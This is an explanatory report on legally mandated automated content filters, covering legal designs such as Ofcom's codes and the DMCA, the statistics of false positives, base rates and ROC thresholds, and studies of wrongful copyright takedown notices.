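# When mandated automated filtering does more harm than good

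## What is a mandated filter, and how can it go wrong?

A mandated filter is an automated detector that a law requires, or in effect compels, a company to run on what its users post, send or do. The usual targets are images of child sexual abuse, terrorist propaganda, pirated films and fraud. Large online services carry far more material than people could review, so a lawmaker who wants these targets found has to rely on software, which misses some of them and flags some innocent things.

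In one case from July 2026, the chat service Discord had been banning people for posting pictures of chessboards and screenshots from the video game Minecraft, which displays a player's belongings in a grid. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that one user said Discord had flagged such a screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account. Discord's chief technology officer counted about 200 wrongful bans over grid-like images in a single weekend and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless pictures, according to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. The system compares uploads with known harmful material, and the company conceded that "similarity matching can produce false positives" (quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*). A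 flag should only have paused the user's uploads until an employee had looked at the picture, but a bug turned the pause into a ban.

Those reports give no indication that a legal order caused the bans. A legal order matters because a company can normally loosen or switch off a filter that works badly, but may not be free to do so under a mandate.

### Three legal designs

Under *notice and takedown*, a company that is told a particular post breaks the law must remove it or risk liability, but it does not have to look for such posts itself. Some version of this rule exists in every major legal system, according to a survey of the research by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Automation still plays a part, because large copyright holders use software to send notices in bulk. The company receiving a notice seldom knows the facts behind the complaint, so its cheapest and safest course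 is to comply without asking questions.

A *duty to search* goes further, because the company must look for unlawful material before anyone complains. Britain is building such a system under its Online Safety Act 2023. The Act puts general duties on online services, and the regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice that recommend ways to meet them. A service that ignores the codes must still satisfy the Act in some other way. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, published on 16 November, recommends that certain services search for known child abuse images and known terrorist content, and use technology that can detect previously unidentified abuse images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse had already recommended, in May, searching for sexual images shared without consent. The November measures are not yet in force. The minister responsible laid them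 before Parliament on the day of publication, and if neither House objects within 40 days, Ofcom may issue them and they take effect 21 days later, as Murray (2026) explains in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*. The European Union has so far taken a different approach. Its Digital Services Act forbids governments to impose general monitoring obligations on platforms, a contrast that the lawyer Graham Smith draws in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025).

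The remaining design is *liability that compels a search*, in which the law need not mention a filter. Suppose a statute makes a video site pay damages for every pirated film its users upload, unless the site can show that it did its best to keep the film off. If users upload a million videos a day, no staff could watch them all, so the site buys a detector. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive works roughly this way. The law lets the company choose its own means, but a detector is the only practical choice. The company also sets the detector's sensitivity, knowing that it pays for what the detector misses.

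These designs differ in how much lawful material reaches the detector. A notice identifies one item that somebody already suspects. A duty to search, or a liability with the same effect, sends everyone's uploads through the detector, and nearly all of them are lawful.

### Matching and classifying

Filters use two quite different kinds of software to detect content. *Algorithmic content moderation*, by Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, calls them hash matching and predictive machine learning.

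In hash matching, an analyst first confirms that an image shows abuse. A program then computes a short numerical fingerprint of the file (the hash), which goes on a shared list. The service computes the fingerprint of every new upload and checks it against the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, has shared more than nine million fingerprints, according to Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*.

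With the strictest kind of fingerprint, changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, so anyone could avoid a match by cropping a picture. Many systems therefore use *perceptual* hashes, which give similar numbers to images that look similar, and count a near match as a match. This catches cropped copies, but an unrelated picture can also be close enough to something on the list to count as a match. The rate of these false matches is less certain than the industry's figures suggest. Wilde notes that no method has been published for the widely quoted rate of one in a trillion, and that outside researchers have had to test with substitute data because they cannot access the real database.

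Developers train a classifier on examples instead of giving it a list, and it scores each new item by how closely the item resembles the harmful examples. Only a classifier can find a photograph taken yesterday, a grooming conversation, or a fraud in new wording. It can also make stranger mistakes, because it learns whatever patterns in the training examples happen to predict the label. When a German cybercrime unit tried out classifiers in its research, they made the understandable mistake of flagging babies in nappies, but they also flagged flowers.

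A classifier's accuracy on unseen material is hard to measure. Wilde argues that measuring it is impossible even in principle, because there is no set of correct answers to check the classifier against. That seems too strong, since people can count false alarms in a sample of what the classifier flagged and misses in a random sample of what it let pass. But if one image in 10,000 is unlawful, reviewers would have to look through about 100,000 pictures to find ten unlawful ones, and on a messaging service those would be private pictures of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The count would also go out of date as offenders changed their habits to avoid detection. Wilde's point is therefore a strong practical objection to classifiers, though it applies far less to matching against a list.

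### Counting the errors

Whichever method the software uses, an item is either harmful or innocent, and the detector either flags it or lets it through. That gives four possible outcomes. Take 1,000 items, of which 10 are harmful, and an invented detector with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 8 (correct flags) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Innocent | 8 (false alarms) | 982 (correctly left alone) | 990 |
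| Total | 16 | 984 | 1,000 |

The two errors are the *miss*, or false negative, and the *false alarm*, or false positive. Four rates follow from the table:

- The **base rate** is the share of all screened items that are truly harmful: 10 in 1,000, or 1%.
- The **detection rate** is the share of harmful items that the detector flags: 8 in 10, or 80%. Engineers also call it recall or the true positive rate.
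- The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent items that the detector flags: 8 in 990, or about 0.8%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful: 8 in 16, or 50%.

This detector gets 990 of the 1,000 items right, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as "99% accurate". Yet half the people it flags have done nothing wrong. A program that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate, since it would be wrong only about the 10 harmful items. When harmful items are rare, accuracy mostly reflects the share of items that are harmless.

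The gap widens as harmful items become rarer. If the same detector, with the same detection and false positive rates, scans a million items of which 100 are harmful, it flags 80 harmful items and about 8,080 innocent ones. Only about one flag in a hundred is right, yet the detector's accuracy rises slightly, to 99.2%. Even if "99% accurate" meant that a detector was right about 99% of harmful items and 99% of innocent ones, it would produce 99 correct flags and 9,999 false ones on the same million items.

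The base rate depends largely on whom the filter screens. The German classifiers that flagged flowers had false positive rates of 5 to 7% on material that police had already seized from suspects. If 300 of 1,000 seized pictures are unlawful, a 6% false positive rate produces 42 false alarms, which an investigator can review in an afternoon. If 100 of a million ordinary pictures are unlawful, the same rate produces about 60,000 false alarms.

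The "false positive rate" is the share of innocent items that are wrongly flagged, but people often use the phrase for the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, these figures are 0.8% and 50% respectively. In its 2025 draft code, which SCL reproduces in part, Ofcom asked companies to consider "the proportion of detected content that is a false positive", which is the 50% figure. A company that reported the 0.8% figure instead would make its filter look about sixty times better.

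The table also doesn't show whether the right person bears the consequences of a flag, only whether the detector was right about the item. According to Wilde, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations in 2024 after finding that the people referred to them were innocent. Somebody had hijacked these people's social media accounts and posted real abuse material there, so the table would count all those referrals as correct flags.

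### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A classifier does not produce a yes or a no. It produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be before the system acts. That cut-off is the *threshold*. Matching by similarity has one too, namely how close two fingerprints must be to count as the same picture. The scores of harmful and innocent items almost always overlap, so no cut-off separates them cleanly. If the company raises the threshold, the detector gives fewer false alarms and misses more. If the company lowers it, the reverse happens. Here is the invented detector again, on the same 1,000 items, at three settings:

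| Threshold | Harmful items flagged (of 10) | Innocent items flagged (of 990) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| Middle | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Low | 9 | 60 | 13% |

Switching the filter from the middle setting to the low one catches one more harmful item but also causes 52 more false alarms. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the harmful item is and what happens to the 52 items flagged by mistake.

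An *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from wartime radar) shows all these settings at once. The horizontal axis is the false positive rate, the vertical axis is the detection rate, and each threshold gives one point. The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it is so low that the detector flags everything. Random guessing would trace the straight diagonal between those corners. A useful detector's curve bows above the diagonal, towards the top left corner, where a detector would catch everything and wrongly flag nothing. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, so catching more without raising the false positive rate takes a better detector.

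A law that requires more detection without requiring better technology makes companies move to the right along their existing ROC curve, which produces more false alarms. The curve also doesn't include the base rate. A detector has the same curve on a seized hard drive and on a national messaging service, but its precision may differ a hundredfold between them, so a legislator cannot tell from a supplier's ROC curve alone how many of the flags will be right.

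### What a flag leads to

The harm of a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. A mild consequence is a wrong label, such as one marking a genuine photograph as AI-generated. A flag can also cost the uploader money, as when a copyright system redirects a video's advertising income to somebody else. More serious consequences include the platform removing the post, closing the account or sending a report to the police. Ofcom's November measures, for example, recommend that services ban users who share child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

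In the best-known severe case, described in The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), Google's software flagged medical photographs taken by a San Francisco father identified only as Mark. Google disabled his account in February 2021. Mark lost emails, contacts, a phone plan and the pictures of his son's first years, and police investigated him for nearly ten months before concluding that no crime had occurred, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. EFF, an American digital rights group that also describes a similar case in Houston, reports that Google still refused to reinstate the account after seeing evidence of the police decision. The software probably identified what the pictures showed correctly, but it could not detect why Mark had taken them.

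Discord's chessboard case also shows that the harm from false matches depends on what happens after them. If the upload pause had worked as the company designed it, the detector would have made the same errors, but each affected user would have had only a short wait and hardly anyone would have heard about it.

False alarms also take up the time of the people who check them. The North Rhine-Westphalia unit has thirteen prosecutors for this work, who each completed well over a thousand investigations in 2025. A prosecutor had to read each of the 2,300 mistaken referrals before the unit could drop it.

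This report therefore calls a detector "weak" only in relation to a task, when its error rates are too high given how rare its target is and how much harm its mistakes do. In machine learning, a "weak learner" is a method that does only slightly better than guessing, whatever the task. A detector can be excellent by that standard and still be too weak for a mandate. For example, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand innocent messages would do very well at sorting spam into a folder. But on a service that carries a billion messages a day and reports every flag to the police, it would wrongly report about a million innocent messages a day.

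## At what error rates does a filter do more harm than good?

According to estimates cited in bidt's *Chat control decoded*, a filter for text messages should wrongly flag no more than 0.001% of them. That would still be about 100,000 of the ten billion messages that people in the EU send each day. Whether 0.001% is low enough depends on how many messages are harmful, how many of those the filter finds, and what happens to the senders of the wrongly flagged ones.

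### The break-even condition

Take a single item passing through a filter. With a probability equal to the base rate it is harmful, and the detector then flags it with a probability equal to the detection rate, which brings the benefit of one correct flag. Otherwise the item is innocent, and the detector flags it with a probability equal to the false positive rate, which does the harm of one wrongful flag. Screening also costs something whatever the result: computing, staff, and the intrusion on privacy when software inspects someone's message or photograph at all. On average, then:

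> net benefit per item = (base rate × detection rate × benefit of a correct flag) − ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate × harm of a wrongful flag) − fixed cost per item

Leave the fixed cost aside for now. The filter does more good than harm only if

> detection rate ÷ false positive rate > ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate) × cost ratio

where the cost ratio is the harm of one wrongful flag divided by the benefit of one correct flag. The left side describes the detector and the right side describes the task, so the right side is the *required ratio*. If one item in 10,000 is harmful, and a wrongful flag does as much harm as a correct flag does good, the detector must flag harmful items at 9,999 times the rate at which it flags innocent ones.

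The same condition has two other forms. A legislator who wants to know the highest tolerable false positive rate can rearrange it:

> highest tolerable false positive rate = detection rate × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) ÷ cost ratio

And anyone who can check a sample of flags can compare the filter's precision with a break-even value:

> break-even precision = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

This last form doesn't include the base rate because precision already reflects it. If a wrongful flag does as much harm as a correct one does good, at least half the flags must be correct to avoid net harm. If a correct flag does nine times as much good as a wrongful one does harm, one in ten is enough.

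Doctors face the same choice when they use a test to decide who should have a painful procedure. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced a now common way to judge such tests by their consequences. Its measure, net benefit, is the formula above without the fixed cost, divided by the benefit of a correct flag, so it is measured in units of correct flags. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) traces the underlying calculation back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce.

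*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. This doctor accepts nine needless biopsies per cancer found, and so treats a needless biopsy as one ninth as bad as a missed cancer. The paper's hypothetical test finds 40% of the cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men, a ratio of 4. Because 10% of the men tested have the cancer, the test does more good than harm at any ratio above 1. If one man in 10,000 had it, the same doctor would need a ratio of about 1,100.

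Doctors and legislators both make a value judgement when they weigh the harm of a false positive against the harm of a missed case. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of ratios between these harms, alongside the results of treating everybody and treating nobody. People who disagree about the ratio can then see whether their disagreement changes the decision.

### A million items

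In the earlier example, 100 of a million items are harmful. The table shows the results for a filter that detects 90% of them, at two false positive rates.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongful flags | 9,999 | 100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 47% |
| Wrongful flags that one catch must be worth | 111 | 1.1 |

At an error rate of 1%, the filter does more good than harm only if the benefit of catching one harmful item outweighs the harm of 111 wrongful flags. That might be justified if a flag delays a post for an hour and the harmful items are images of child abuse. It is much harder to justify if a flag closes an account and sends a report to the police. At 0.01%, the benefit of catching one harmful item has to outweigh the harm of only slightly more than one wrongful flag.

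Better detection would barely have helped, because even if the first filter caught all 100 harmful items, it would still wrongly flag 100 items for each one it caught. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare its target is.

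Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, so the share depends mostly on the false alarm rate. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Software that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. Some of the software that matched known attack patterns came close to the target, but its detection rate fell sharply when the attacks were new. Hash matching and classifiers differ in much the same way.

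Criminal courts face the same problem, although what they try to predict is far more common. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) examines the scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime if released before trial. Where 3% of released defendants are rearrested for violence, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 32 for half of its "high risk" flags to be right. Existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6, according to published evidence. At a ratio of 4, about one flag in nine is right.

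Pollanen also shows that an overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In data from a Florida county, a widely used tool called COMPAS wrongly flagged 4.9% of white defendants and 14.2% of Black defendants as likely to commit violence. A filter that passes the test for its users overall could likewise fail it for speakers of one dialect or members of one religion.

A filter can pass with a better detector or an easier task. Medicine often makes the task easier. Health services invite only people over 50 for bowel and breast cancer screening, as heise online's *Unprovoked mass surveillance* points out, because these cancers are more common among them. If a filter screened only accounts that already gave grounds for suspicion, and one item in 100 from those accounts was harmful, the required ratio at equal harm and benefit would be 99 instead of 9,999.

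A regulator's tests of a detector can also mislead if harmful content is more common in the test set than on real services. In its proposals for accrediting detection technology, Ofcom accepts that terrorist and child abuse content is rare on most services, but says its test sets may contain a higher share of harmful material. This is reasonable, because a realistic set would need an enormous number of innocent items for every harmful one. But precision measured on a set with a higher share of harmful material is almost useless to a legislator. If half of the test items were harmful, the filter with the 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99% instead of 0.9%.

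### The cost of looking

The fixed cost applies to every item, including the innocent ones the filter leaves alone. If screening costs five cents an item, a million items cost $50,000, and each of the 90 correct flags must be worth about $556 to cover that, before counting the cost of false alarms.

Computing is cheap, so when a mandate covers private messages, the loss of privacy is likely to be a bigger drawback of scanning than the expense. Vickers and colleagues offer a useful way to quantify the burden of a medical test, which is to ask how many patients a doctor would put through a *perfect* test to find one true case. Suppose a legislature would let flawless software read at most 5,000 private messages to find one harmful message. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, no filter can meet that limit, because even flawless software would have to read 10,000 messages for each harmful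 one it finds. A company therefore can't answer this privacy objection by promising fewer false alarms.

Some people hold that searching everyone's private messages without suspicion is wrong no matter what it achieves. The formula can't show whether they are right, and it can represent their view only as a fixed harm that no benefit could outweigh.

### The best threshold, and what a quota does to it

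The error rates in these examples were fixed, but a company can change them by moving the threshold. Lowering it slightly is worthwhile if the gain in detection rate, divided by the rise in false positive rate, exceeds the required ratio. That quotient is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the required ratio, as Rousson and Zumbrunn show.

This condition is stricter than breaking even. A filter can do more good than harm overall even when its threshold is too low, because the good from its most confident flags can outweigh the harm from its least confident ones.

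A simple model shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose the scores of innocent items follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), and the scores of harmful items follow a curve of the same width centred *g* standard deviations higher. A larger *g* means a better detector. At a threshold *t*, measured in standard deviations above the average innocent score, the slope of the ROC curve is e^(*gt* − *g*²/2). Setting this equal to a required ratio *R* gives the best threshold:

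> *t* = *g*/2 + ln(*R*)/*g*

If one item in 10,000 is harmful and one catch is worth ten wrongful flags, the required ratio is 1,000. The table uses these values to compare two detectors on a million items, first at their best thresholds and then under a law that requires 90% detection. The last column counts each catch as +10 and each wrongful flag as −1.

| Detector | Setting | Harmful items caught (of 100) | Innocent items flagged | Net benefit |
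|---|---|---|---|---|
| *g* = 2 | Best threshold | 0.7 | 4 | +3 |
| *g* = 2 | 90% quota | 90 | 236,000 (24%) | −235,000 |
| *g* = 4 | Best threshold | 61 | 97 | +510 |
| *g* = 4 | 90% quota | 90 | 3,280 (0.3%) | −2,380 |

Without a quota, the operator of the first detector would turn it down until it flagged almost nothing, leaving it nearly useless but also nearly harmless. To meet the quota, the same software has to flag almost a quarter of all innocent material. The second detector is far more accurate and does real good at its best threshold, but a 90% quota makes it harmful too. Its harm exceeds its benefit once the quota rises above about 80%, compared with about 1.5% for the first detector.

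Suppliers often quote the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one. For the first detector that chance is 92%, which would look good in a sales brochure. But neither the curve nor the area under it reflects the base rate. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an area of 0.70 has a precision of about 70% when half the cases are positive and about 10% when 3% are.

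A law that sets a detection quota without mentioning false alarms also implies how many wrongful flags a catch is worth, whether or not anybody intended it. That number depends on how good the detectors are. To break even at 90% detection, a catch must be worth about 36 wrongful flags with the better detector and about 2,600 with the weaker one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) identifies a similar hidden weighting in a popular rule for setting medical thresholds, which maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate. When one case in 10,000 is positive, the rule treats one miss as being as bad as 9,999 false alarms.

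### Do real detectors behave like the model?

Because the model uses two bell curves of equal width, a high enough threshold always leaves a few flags that are nearly all correct. Even a poor detector in the model therefore has some setting that does a little good, but a real detector may have none. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and ran several classifiers on them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

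No threshold gave both high precision and a high detection rate. Precision stayed low even among the highest-scoring tweets, because insults and swearing that attacked no protected group scored as high as real hate speech. When harmless items score as high as the most harmful ones, raising the threshold cannot separate them, and it may be best to turn the automatic filter off.

About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If a filter removed that 3.2%, its precision would be between 4% and 5%, so it would do more good than harm only if one correct removal outweighed about 21 wrongful ones. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms should use the scores to decide what people review first. Using them this way changes the calculation, and whether human review can make up for a weak detector is a separate question.

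A platform that is free to choose may well accept a low detection rate. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examines 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network that puts warning labels on posts. Human annotators judged 27 of the posts unsafe. Bluesky had labelled six of those and none of the safe posts, for a detection rate of 22% and a precision of 100%. Six labels are too few to establish the precision, because a service whose labels were right only 60% of the time would still get six out of six about once in twenty tries. Bluesky also leaves some of the harms it missed to human moderators. It labelled six of the ten posts with harms that its automated labels cover. Even so, a rule requiring 90% detection would demand a rate far above Bluesky's current one.

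### Very large harms

A filter with low precision can still do more good than harm. Suppose one item in 100 million would lead to a catastrophe, a correct flag prevents $1 billion of damage, and a wrongful flag costs somebody $10. Harmless items outnumber harmful ones by about 100 million to one, but a correct flag saves 100 million times as much as a wrongful flag costs. The required ratio of true positive rate to false positive rate is therefore about 1, so any detector better than guessing would do more good than harm.

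In the table, the weaker detector did best when it caught under 1% of harmful items. Now it does best with a threshold that catches 84% of them and wrongly flags 16% of everything else. Only about one flag in 19 million would be right, yet on 100 million items the filter would on average prevent $841 million of damage at a cost of $159 million in false alarms. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and argues that it should move towards more false alarms as the stakes rise.

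The arithmetic is sound, but each of its inputs is open to dispute. If a wrongful flag blocks a scientist's work for a week and costs $1,000, the required ratio rises from 1 to 100. If the true rate is one in a billion, the ratio rises tenfold, and nobody can measure such a rare event well enough to rule that rate out. The $1 billion figure also assumes that the flag prevents the damage, but someone who receives 19 million false alarms for each real one will probably miss the real one. Axelsson cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false.

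A required ratio of 1 also means that flagging everything would do as much good as harm. A filter for such a harm therefore has to do better than both doing nothing and taking universal precautions, such as checking every customer who orders a dangerous material. The large-harm argument is strongest where a wrongful flag does very little harm and the response to each flag is automatic, and much weaker where a flag leads to an investigation.

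### What the mandate adds

A mandate should be judged only by what it changes. If companies already run the filter at the required setting, the law adds no catches or false alarms, and its main effect is to stop them from adjusting the filter later. If they run it at a different setting, the law's effect is the difference in catches and false alarms between the two settings.

Quotas look worse when only their added effects are counted. Suppose the better detector in the table already runs voluntarily at its best threshold and catches 61 of the 100 harmful items. A 90% quota then adds 29 catches and about 3,180 wrongful flags, or 109 wrongful flags for each extra catch. Dividing all the wrongful flags by all the catches gives only 36, but that figure includes the 61 catches that would have happened without the law.

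Companies already moderate some types of content much more than others. Five months after the tweets appeared, Tonneau and colleagues found that about 80% of the hateful ones were still online. Twitter's users or staff had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than harmless ones, whereas the removal rate for scams was about 29 percentage points higher than for neutral tweets. A mandate therefore had much more room to improve the handling of hate speech than of scams, at least on Twitter.

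A mandate may not improve moderation even where there is room for improvement. A German law in force at the time required large platforms to remove unlawful hate speech, yet hate speech in German disappeared no more often than hate speech in languages without such a law. Tonneau and colleagues suggest this may be because platforms were fined for failures in reporting and procedure rather than for leaving hate speech up.

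People also change their behavior in response to filters. Some of those who want to share unlawful material will alter it until the detector misses it, which lowers the detection rate over time. Others will move to a service that the law does not cover. Innocent users have no reason to change what they do, so the harm from false alarms stays the same. If half of the people whom a filter blocks share the same material elsewhere, the average benefit of a catch is roughly halved, and a catch must be worth twice as many wrongful flags to justify the filter. In the example with 100 wrongful flags and 90 correct ones, that number rises from about 1.1 to 2.2. The filter still passes for anyone who values a catch at ten wrongful flags, but a filter that only just passed before would now fail.

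### When nobody knows the base rate

Often no one knows how common the target is. Even with 540,000 labelled tweets, Tonneau and colleagues could only estimate that people posted between about 7,700 and 15,200 violent hateful tweets a day in the eight languages. The uncertainty is much greater for private messages. The table shows the better filter from the million-item example, with 90% detection and a 0.01% false positive rate, at different base rates.

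| Base rate | Precision | Wrongful flags that one catch must be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8% | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 111 |

A government that doesn't know the base rate of harmful items can't give a single answer, but it can calculate the base rate at which the filter breaks even. If catching one harmful item is worth ten wrongful flags, this filter breaks even when about one item in 90,000 is harmful. People who disagree about the base rate then only need to settle whether it is above or below that figure.

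Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, recommend the same practice in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* for the number of wrongful removals, which is also hard to observe. They point out that successful appeals set a minimum for this number, because each one is a removal that the platform itself reversed. In their hypothetical example, a platform with a target of at most 3% wrongful removals removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of the removals on appeal. An unknown number of those reversals may themselves have been mistakes, so they report the point at which their conclusion would fail: the platform missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified.

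Appeals give only a minimum estimate of a filter's errors, because many people never appeal. A low number of appeals may mean that the filter makes few mistakes, or that the people it wrongly flags have given up.

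## How much lawful material do copyright systems wrongly hit?

Copyright enforcement has produced a large public record of automated flags, and researchers have checked samples of it to see how many were right. Most of the evidence comes from two American systems: the removal notices that rights holders send to Google's search engine, and Content ID, the software YouTube uses to compare uploads with copyrighted works. American law requires neither, but a legislature that mandated copyright filtering would get something much like them.

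### The American procedure

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998. Under section 512 of the Act, an online service owes no damages for its users' infringements if it follows a fixed procedure:

1. A rights holder, or an agent, sends the service a signed notice that names the copyrighted work, gives the location of the offending material and supplies contact details. The sender declares a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that the notice is accurate. Only the claim to represent the owner carries the penalty of perjury.
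2. The service promptly removes the material and tells the person who posted it.
3. That person may send a counter-notice, which states under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepts the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. The service restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the rights holder has sued by then.

Nobody has to show that the complaint is correct before the material comes down, and even if the uploader gets it restored, it will have been offline for about two weeks.

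Few people send counter-notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on accounts from nearly three dozen services and notice senders, and the services generally called the counter-notice procedure impractical. Many had never received a counter-notice, according to WILMap's summary of the research, *DMCA Classic, DMCA Turbo* (2016). Uploaders often know too little about the complaint to answer it, and answering exposes even lawful users to legal risk.

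Rights holders have the opposite complaint. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate* (Madigan and Hartline, 2016) argues that the system favours infringers, because after a counter-notice the owner must either tolerate the copy or pay for a federal lawsuit. Both complaints can be true, since a lawsuit costs more than most posts are worth to anyone. Courts therefore hardly ever rule on whether the removed material was lawful, and outsiders have to estimate how much was removed wrongly.

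The counter-notice is even less useful against a search engine. Madigan and Hartline point out that Google removes links it collected itself, so there is no uploader to alert.

### How software took over the sending

Most of the services that Urban and colleagues interviewed still work roughly as Congress imagined. They receive dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and an employee reads each one. Google's search engine receives far more requests. Rights holders asked Google to remove 3.8 million links in 2011 and 565 million in 2015, according to *Copyrighting Copywrongs* (Seng, 2021). Over the same period, the average notice grew from about 30 links to about 430.

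Senders use software that searches the web for digital fingerprints, titles or keywords and then writes the notices. Google made this easier in 2011 with a programme that lets trusted senders submit in bulk, and in 2013 it lifted its cap on the number of links. Urban and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which easier sending brought more notices, recipients automated their handling of them, and sending became easier still. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that by 2025 Google was processing more than five billion requests a year. Many of them concerned pages that were not in Google's index.

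### What reviewers found in 1,826 requests

Urban and colleagues obtained six months of notices (May to October 2013) from Lumen, a public archive that receives copies from Google and a few other companies. The notices contained 108 million requests, 99.8% of which concerned Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law students took a random sample of 1,826 requests and compared the work named in each with the page it targeted, using a detailed handbook and regular consistency checks.

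In 4.2% of the requests, the page clearly did not match the work. For example, a notice meant to remove a song by the singer Usher, sent on behalf of the British record industry, targeted a film called "House of Usher". If the sample is representative, about 4.5 million requests in those six months had the wrong target, with a range of 3.6 to 5.6 million from sampling error alone.

The headlines used a larger figure, 28.4%, which is the share of requests whose validity the reviewers found questionable for any reason. These are its main components:

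| What the reviewers found | Share of requests | Did the request hit lawful material? |
|---|---|---|
| The page did not match the work | 4.2% | Probably, unless the page infringed something else |
| The notice did not properly meet the legal requirements, mostly because it identified the work or the material poorly | 15.4% | Unknown, since the page may still have been pirated |
| The use might qualify as fair use | 7.3% | Sometimes, but only a court could settle it |
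| Any problem, including others | 28.4% | Between a few of them and all of them |

Fair use is the American rule that permits some copying without permission, such as for criticism or parody. Madigan and Hartline correctly object that a remix or cover version is not automatically fair use, and that an arguable defence does not make a notice wrong. They are also right about the poorly identified works, because a notice can describe a film so badly that nobody could verify the complaint and still point to a pirated copy of it. The 28.4% therefore measures how many requests a careful reader would have wanted to investigate. Even the mismatches are an imperfect count of lawful pages, because more than two thirds of all requests targeted file-sharing sites, where a film other than the one named in the request may also be pirated.

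By the time reviewers checked the pages, 26% of the targets had disappeared. Urban and colleagues assumed that those removals were proper and kept them in the calculation, which lowers the published error rates. If all the mismatches were among the pages that reviewers could still see, the mismatch rate for those pages was about 5.7%. Seng objects that lawful pages are more likely to survive, so a late check exaggerates the errors and the published rates are upper limits. That would follow if the missing pages had been excluded, but they were not. Google also withheld some of the notices it had refused, so the archive is probably missing some of the worst ones. The one bias that raises the rates is that some pages had changed since the notice, and Madigan and Hartline complain that the 4.2% mismatch rate includes such ambiguous cases.

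### People make worse notices than software does

Urban and colleagues drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search. These came mostly from individuals and small businesses, who usually wrote them without detection software. Of these requests, 70.2% were questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and all of that person's requests concerned something copyright does not cover. Without this sender, the figure was 36.8%, still higher than for web search. About one in nine of the remaining requests raised a fair use question, and nearly one in six may have concerned material that copyright does not cover.

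An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter covered 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, before automated sending took off, and found serious questions about the copyright claim in 31% of them. The categories differ too much to compare closely with 2013, but there is no sign that automated notices replaced more careful human ones. Software seems to have changed the kind of mistake. Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)* reports that the problems in automated notices were mostly with identifying the work, while those in small senders' notices were mostly weak claims.

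Software also multiplied the number of mistakes. Image search received about 33,000 requests in the six months, and about 70% of them, or 23,000, were questionable. Web search had about 4.5 million clear mismatches.

### Counting errors by machine

Seng, a law professor in Singapore, gave up close reading so that he could cover more notices. He used a program to check more than three million notices sent to Google from 2011 to 2015, which contained over a billion requests. The program looked for faults that software can recognise, such as an empty field.

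At least 5.5% of notices contained a complaint with no description of the copyrighted work, and 9.8% contained a complaint that gave no web address to remove. Neither figure measures wrongful removals. A complaint without an address removes nothing, and Seng suggests that the senders' software had probably deleted doubtful addresses and left the empty complaint behind. Some of these formal errors were easy to prevent. The share of notices with a missing description fell from 9.6% in 2013 to 0.05% in 2015, probably because Google tightened its submission rules.

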